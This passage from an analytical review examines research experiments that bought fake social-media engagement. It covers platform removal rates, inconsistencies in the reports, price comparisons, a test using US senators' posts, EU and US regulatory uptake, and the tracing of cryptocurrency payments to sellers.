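- TikTok's remaining engagement is 83.13 per cent in the text and 68.13 per cent in the table. The first figure would put TikTok close to Instagram, the second ahead of Facebook and VK. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers, which favours 83.13, but nothing in the report settles it.
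- The summary credits X with removing about half of the fake accounts, while the detailed results give 82 per cent. Half was X's result in 2024. The same summary dates the experiment to two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which was also true in 2024, so some of the wording may be left over from the previous report.
- The sum of €252 appears both as the cost of the main purchase and as the cost of a separate test of advertisements. The advertising costs add up to €251 (€130 for the campaigns and €121 for comments), so the sum probably belongs there. That leaves no reliable price for the main purchase.

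### Deleted accounts, surviving likes

Removing a fake account does not always remove its engagement. In 2025, VK removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70 per cent of the fake engagement online. Bluesky removed 55 per cent of the accounts and none of the engagement, while X removed 82 per cent of the accounts and 57 per cent of the engagement.

The researchers had met this problem in the first round, when Instagram's counts of likes and comments never fell, even after the platform had blocked the accounts behind them. VK marks comments from deleted users by changing the profile picture, but Bay and Fredheim pointed out that people scrolling past still see the inflated numbers. If the count stays the same after the accounts disappear, the seller has to replace them, but the customer's post still looks popular. Removing a large share of the accounts may therefore make the trade more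 expensive in the long run while doing little about orders already delivered.

### Advertisements and AI-generated posts

In the 2025 round, the researchers also tested advertising on five platforms. Their advertisements, run from bought accounts, received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then bought comments on the advertisements. After 72 hours, the number of comments that had appeared was 340 per cent of the number ordered on Instagram, about 25 per cent on X, 21 per cent on YouTube, less than 1 per cent on Facebook and zero on TikTok. TikTok did best on this test, although it removed the smallest share of fake accounts.

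Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues expected the views, unlike the comments, to come naturally as the platforms distributed the advertisements, and did not buy them from a seller. Many of the viewers were therefore presumably real people, whereas earlier experiments had kept real users out. The result shows that a bought account could get advertisements published, but the 206,234 views are not fake engagement like that counted in the other totals.

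For the test of AI-generated content, the researchers bought equal amounts of engagement for AI-generated and manually written posts. The engagement arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster on the manual ones on Facebook, YouTube and VK. The researchers took the slower delivery to AI-generated posts on those three platforms as a sign that the platforms were better at detecting AI-generated manipulation. This is weak evidence, because delivery times also depend on when a seller starts processing an order. The team's system for writing and publishing posts without human intervention worked on every platform.

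### Too small to catch?

The companies mainly object that the tests are too small and harmless to trigger their defences. In talks about the 2021 round, they told the researchers that they prioritise content likely to cause harm or reach many people, and that their systems would catch a larger operation. Bay and Fredheim accepted that they could not test this, since they could not run a large-scale manipulation campaign. They replied that cheap commercial accounts leave an obvious trail, so a platform that misses them is unlikely to detect a more careful operator automatically. They added that manipulators already spread their activity across more accounts and posts, and over a longer period.

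Some evidence suggests that dull posts on unknown accounts are not a special case. When the researchers bought engagement for European commissioners' posts in 2019, the official accounts were not consistently better protected. Facebook removed 27 per cent of the fake likes on verified accounts and 5 per cent on ordinary ones, but Twitter removed 1 per cent of the fake comments on verified accounts and 37 per cent on ordinary ones. The later test with US senators led to a similar conclusion. But the posts in both tests were also old and apolitical, so neither test shows what would happen in a live political argument.

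After the 2024 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues thought their experiment had probably escaped detection because it was so small. The next year they bought about four times as much engagement, and the platforms removed far more of it. Better enforcement would explain this, but so would a larger order crossing the thresholds that the companies had described. The researchers changed the scale, the number of sellers and how long they waited to check the accounts all in the same round, so their data can't separate the two explanations. Placing a small and a large order with the same sellers in the same month would help to separate them.

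Fewer companies now discuss the findings with the researchers. In early 2022 Twitter, TikTok, Meta and Google all met them to discuss the 2021 round. Only TikTok and YouTube responded the following year. In 2024 every company the researchers contacted except X replied, but only Meta and TikTok discussed the findings.

After the 2021 round, Twitter said it had removed 90 per cent of the accounts that interacted with the researchers' posts, through automated enforcement and its own investigations. The researchers had sent the companies a sample of the manipulated content, so some of these removals may have resulted from that tip. Still, it is plausible that the platform removes fake accounts slowly. In 2024, the team rechecked the accounts it had reported two years earlier, and only 11.3 per cent of those on X were still active, compared with 82 to 95 per cent on YouTube and TikTok. A four-week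 test misses such delayed removals, though by then the fake likes have already had any effect they were going to have.

TikTok was the only company to respond in 2025. It described its policies, specialist teams, machine-learning models and monitoring of the resale market, and cited the round's figures as evidence that it was improving. It also attributed trends in manipulation to wider market forces and attackers' changing methods. The researchers then gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the ones the researchers had kept back. Its routine detection had missed the activity, but it evidently could remove it once someone pointed it out.

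### Scores, half-lives and prices

The research team sets the scores by joint judgement, and changes in method can alter them substantially. In 2020 the team ranked Facebook first at blocking the creation of fake accounts, based on its own attempts to register. In 2021 it used the market price of fake accounts instead, and Facebook came last, at 1.3 cents an account. In 2022 it combined the lowest available price with registration attempts, and Facebook was first again.

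The timing of the reports is another weakness in the scores for responding to them. In 2025 the researchers reported accounts five weeks after the purchase, when X and VK had already deleted most of the fakes. The accounts left to report were probably the hardest to detect. X and VK removed only 2.5 and 2 per cent of those reported, the lowest rates of the seven platforms.

In the early rounds, the researchers also estimated a half-life, the time a platform takes to remove half of the fake accounts. They watched for only a few weeks, so a long half-life is an extrapolation. If a platform removes a share *r* of the accounts in 28 days and continues at that rate, the half-life in days is 28 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*). Removing 3 per cent gives about 637 days, 4 per cent about 475 and 5 per cent about 378, so a difference of one percentage point changes the estimate by months. In the 2021 round,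 Bay and Fredheim put Facebook's half-life at 437 days. They called this an improvement on 2020, for which they gave 647 days, although Bay and colleagues had originally given 147 days for that year.

The centre's other long-running measure is the price of a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. In 2020 the basket cost €11.12 on YouTube, €10.44 on Twitter, €8.41 on Facebook, €2.73 on TikTok and €1.24 on Instagram. By 2022 Facebook was the most expensive platform, and YouTube's price had fallen to about a third of its 2018 level. In 2024 prices fell on every platform except VK. In 2025 X was the most expensive and Bluesky the cheapest.

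The researchers' theory that good defences raise prices fits X in 2025, when it removed more than before and its basket became more expensive. But Facebook removed more fake accounts and more fake engagement than in 2024, and its basket still became cheaper. YouTube's price also fell between 2020 and 2022, although it was removing slightly more. Demand may explain part of the difference. In the first round, Bay and Fredheim admitted that they did not know whether YouTube was expensive because it defended itself well or because many customers wanted fake engagement there.

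### Persistence and persuasion

A fake like may survive for four weeks without influencing anyone. The Moscow Times' *Facebook Just Can't Seem to Beat the Russians*, an opinion piece about the 2019 round, cites a study of the Internet Research Agency's accounts that found "no substantial effects" on the political opinions of users who had interacted with them. It cautions that a general conclusion would need much more research, and describes defrauded advertisers as the clearer victims. The study was also about accounts that posted political messages, whereas bought likes and views are supposed to work indirectly, by making a post look popular to people and to the software that ranks posts.

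The companies increasingly try to limit how many people see manipulated content rather than keep every fake account out. Fredheim and colleagues thought outsiders needed more data to judge whether this was enough. After the 2021 round, Twitter told the team that their posts had attracted little or no authentic engagement, which suggested that the manipulation had limited effect. But the researchers had chosen posts that nobody would want to read, so real users might have ignored them anyway.

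As a precaution, the team watched its 2020 posts for reactions from real users. It saw none, although the posts had received an average of more than 8,000 fake views each. This suggests that large numbers of fake views alone did not bring an active audience to trivial posts from unknown accounts. The team did not test whether they would help a post that people already cared about, because it decided it could not do so ethically.

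## How lawmakers and regulators have used the findings

The first purchase experiment checked whether platforms were keeping a promise to the EU. In autumn 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which committed them, among other things, to adopt clear policies against the misuse of bots and to enforce them in the EU. They then reported their progress to the European Commission. Facebook said it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, Google said it had removed more than 3.39 million YouTube channels, and Twitter said it had challenged almost 77 million accounts.

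Bay and Fredheim found these numbers impressive but did not accept them as proof that the platforms' defences worked. A manipulator who fails many times before getting one fake account past a platform adds to the count of blocked accounts but still ends up with an account. The researchers had no access to the companies' data, so they tested the defences from outside. After buying more than 54,000 fake engagements "with little or no resistance", they concluded that self-regulation was not working.

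The centre's researchers made four main recommendations. Platforms should report by common standards, so that outsiders can compare them, and independent auditors should check the reports. A well-funded independent body should oversee the platforms. Platforms should disclose more about the fake accounts that get through and what those accounts do. Lawmakers should also regulate the companies that sell fake engagement. Bay and colleagues repeated all four in 2020. They added that economic, diplomatic and criminal penalties could deter political manipulators, and asked PayPal, Visa and Mastercard to stop payments to companies that sell fake engagement.

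### Who cited the centre in Brussels

By the end of 2022 the EU had a strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation and a binding law, the Digital Services Act. The EU's own documents contain little evidence that the centre contributed to either.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), a staff paper on the Code's first year, lists its four sources: the companies' self-assessments, a report by Europe's media regulators, a consultancy's study and the Commission's own report on the 2019 elections. It does not list the centre's report on its experiment, completed in November 2019. The borrowing that can be traced was by the centre from the Commission. Commission staff complained that the platforms disclosed too little about the "actors, vectors, targets, content, delivery mechanisms and propagation patterns" of manipulative messages, and Bay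 and colleagues quoted that phrase in their first recommendation a few months later.

The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) lists the centre among the organisations the auditors met. The auditors found that the Code had not made platforms accountable. They also thought that counts of removed accounts were of limited use without a baseline for comparison or any way for the Commission to verify them. This is close to Bay and Fredheim's argument, but the auditors' chapter on the Code does not cite the experiment, and any of the platforms, journalists, academics and national authorities they also met could have made the same point. An advisory board of media, academic and civil society representatives had already objected in September 2018, before the companies signed, that the Code contained no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

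The European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022) comes closer to the centre's subject. It states that numerous sellers registered in the EU offer fake likes, followers, comments and shares to anyone, and that relying on the platforms' goodwill "is neither working nor effective". Neither passage cites a source, and the list of documents at the front of the report includes the auditors' work but nothing from the centre. The report also says that Russia and China use these services "on a massive scale" to influence European debate, which goes well beyond the centre's assessment that more than 90 per cent of bought engagement is commercial. Parliament's summary of the resulting resolution, *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union, including disinformation*, records 552 votes in favour, 81 against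 and 60 abstentions.

The EU's diplomatic service publicized the Robotrolling figures through EUvsDisinfo, its campaign against Russian disinformation, which wrote the 2019 summary that LRT relayed. This publicity played no part in making law, but it may have given the figures more official weight than they had. The auditors warned that the public could mistake EUvsDisinfo's output for the EU's official position because the diplomatic service hosts it.

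### Which recommendations became law

EU law reflects the recommendation on oversight more than the others. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including inauthentic use of their services, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission, which could only ask for reports under the 2018 Code, now supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

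Common reporting standards formally exist. The first Code had 15 commitments, and each company chose which ones applied to it. *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's report on its own work under the strengthened Code in early 2024, covers commitments numbered up to 43. They include a shared transparency centre, a permanent task force and monitoring of the Code. The Commission has since prescribed a common format for the transparency reports that the Act requires.

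Comparing platforms is still difficult. In the 2025 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had published no new enforcement figures during the experiment. Meta gave removal figures for Facebook but not Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky offered only partial annual data. Regulators also have not settled what counts as a good defence. According to EFCSN, neither of the first two annual reports on risks under the Act describes any countermeasure as best practice or even good practice.

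The Act also partly meets the demand for transparency by giving researchers vetted by a regulator the right to request data from the largest platforms. But in 2025 the centre's team still had to buy fake engagement to estimate how much of it gets past the platforms.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues write that commercial manipulation remains widely available despite the Act. Some of the bots they identified on X had reposted criticism of the Act. Removal rates rose in 2025, but this doesn't show that the Act is working. The largest improvement was on VK, which the Commission doesn't supervise as a very large platform, and the experiment had no comparison group to isolate the law's effect.

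Neither the Code nor the Act regulates the sellers. In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued a rule in 2024 against selling or buying fake followers, views and similar signs of influence for commercial purposes. The rule closely resembles what the centre had recommended, but this does not prove that the centre influenced it, because the agency had already brought a case against Devumi, a seller of fake followers, in 2019, before the centre published its first purchase experiment. Because the rule covers only commercial purposes, it may not apply to someone who buys likes for a political message.

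### Two senators lend their accounts

Two US senators, the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, took part in the research. In the week before the presidential election of November 2020, Bay and colleagues bought engagement for the senators' posts to test whether platforms protected verified political accounts better than ordinary ones. The companies had promised extra vigilance at the time.

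Both senators gave explicit consent and agreed in advance on which posts the researchers would use. Bay and Fredheim mention no such agreement with the European commissioners whose posts they had used in 2019. The team chose six apolitical posts, one by each senator on each of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. All were at least a month old and no longer drew reactions. The researchers also prepared messages to alert any real user who joined in.

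The table adds up the orders for both senators.

| Platform | Ordered | Delivered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2,000 likes, 100 comments | 1,803 likes, 103 comments | $7.30 |
| Facebook | 2,000 likes, 100 comments, 100 shares | 2,205 likes, 40 comments, 110 shares | $26.30 |
| Twitter | 2,000 likes, 100 replies, 100 retweets | 220 likes, 75 replies, 95 retweets | $28.40 |

Instagram did the least to stop the comments. They appeared within an hour and stayed up throughout the test. The accounts that posted them were crude, with few or no friends and no posts of their own.

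On Facebook, all the likes arrived within an hour, but the platform had removed about half of them by the fourth day, when the seller added more. After eight days, about half the number of likes ordered remained, along with all the shares. The seller could not automate comments and paid people to write them. Most of the accounts that delivered engagement on Facebook seemed to belong to real users, nearly all of them in Asia.

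Twitter blocked the most likes. One senator's post received none. After eight days, the other's had only about a fifth of the likes ordered, but the seller slowly added more and later reached about half. Twitter removed about a tenth of the retweets and none of the replies.

Bay and colleagues saw no difference between the senators' posts and those of ordinary accounts in how much fake engagement was delivered or stayed up, but the platforms responded differently to reports. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, Instagram had removed 16 of 40, Facebook 10 of 60 and Twitter 5 of 50. In the main 2020 experiment, Instagram had removed only 1 of 100 reported accounts in the same time, Facebook 9 and Twitter 7. After three weeks, the removal rates for the senators' posts had apparently risen to 70 per cent on Instagram and 24 per cent on Twitter, and had not changed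 on Facebook. The companies may examine reports more carefully when they involve American politicians. But the samples were small and the accounts differed from those in the main experiment, so cruder fakes could also explain Instagram's result. Bay and colleagues did not rule out other causes.

Murphy said he took part because it was important to understand how vulnerable even verified accounts were, according to Associated Press' *Social Media Manipulation Affects Even US Senators*. He added that the companies were "not doing enough" against paid manipulation. Grassley's office confirmed only that he had participated. Sebastian Bay cited the differences between platforms as a reason for regulation, telling the Associated Press it was "as if you had cars with and without seatbelts". YouTube replied that it had removed more than two million videos for breaking its spam rules in the third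 quarter of 2020. Bay and Fredheim had found this kind of figure unconvincing a year earlier.

The Associated Press article, published when the results came out, reports that two senators were willing to help with the research and that one senator called for more action. It mentions no bill, hearing or change in American law.

### Following the payments

As part of the 2025 experiment, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which analyses suspicious transactions, tried to trace the researchers' payments to the sellers. The researchers had made ten cryptocurrency payments totalling about $230 on a single day, through the exchanges Binance and Bybit.

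Six of the payments went to the wallets of two payment companies, Cryptomus and Heleket, which pool their customers' funds. The blockchain, the public record of transactions, shows money entering the pool but not which customer made each later withdrawal. Tracing the money further would require the companies' cooperation or legal assistance from another country.

The other four payments went to deposit addresses at Binance that appeared to belong to individual sellers, so the investigators could add up what else those addresses had received:

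| Seller's label | First transaction | Incoming transactions | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | September 2023 | 681 | $265,261 |
| UK2 | July 2023 | 1,307 | $123,714 |
| US1 | April 2023 | 42 | $36,152 |
| UK1 | January 2025 | 77 | $7,808 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues count RU1's income from November 2023 in their summary, but their detailed analysis runs from the address's first use on 5 September 2023 to 30 October 2025. Income averaged about $10,200 a month over that longer period. The seller probably uses other addresses as well. Activity was very high in 2024, a year of many elections, and fell afterwards, but this is weak evidence of political demand because the payments don't show what the customers bought.

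### A possible sanctions breach

The payments to RU1 raise a legal question for Binance under the EU's sanctions against Russia. Article 5b(2) of Council Regulation 833/2014 prohibited companies from providing cryptocurrency wallets, accounts or custody to Russian nationals, residents of Russia and entities established there. On 24 October 2025 the EU widened the ban to cryptocurrency services in general and to some payment services. RU1's address received money before and after that date.

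The investigators did not know which Binance company provided the wallet, or the wallet holder's nationality, residence or place of establishment, and both would be needed to prove a breach. The company matters because the group has several EU registrations, but EU sanctions do not necessarily apply to every part of it. The label RU1 does not establish where the holder is based, since the researchers warn that their labels need not match a seller's verified location or identity. The belief that the operator is based in Russia comes from unnamed experts. The link between the address and the seller is also an inference, drawn from the researchers' own payment and the pattern of other transfers, because the tracing software did not identify the owner.

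A proven breach would not make selling fake likes illegal. The ban depends on who the customer is, so it would also apply to a Russian wallet holder in an innocent trade, but not to a British or American seller. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore also want sanctions on companies that offer manipulation services, wherever they are, but do not say which authority should impose them or on what legal basis. They also recommend closer cooperation between financial intelligence units and cryptocurrency companies, which looks more practical because those companies can see who owns an account.

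The centre returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), which argued for disrupting hostile actors. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference. It is unclear whether any authority had sought Binance's records on RU1 by December 2026.
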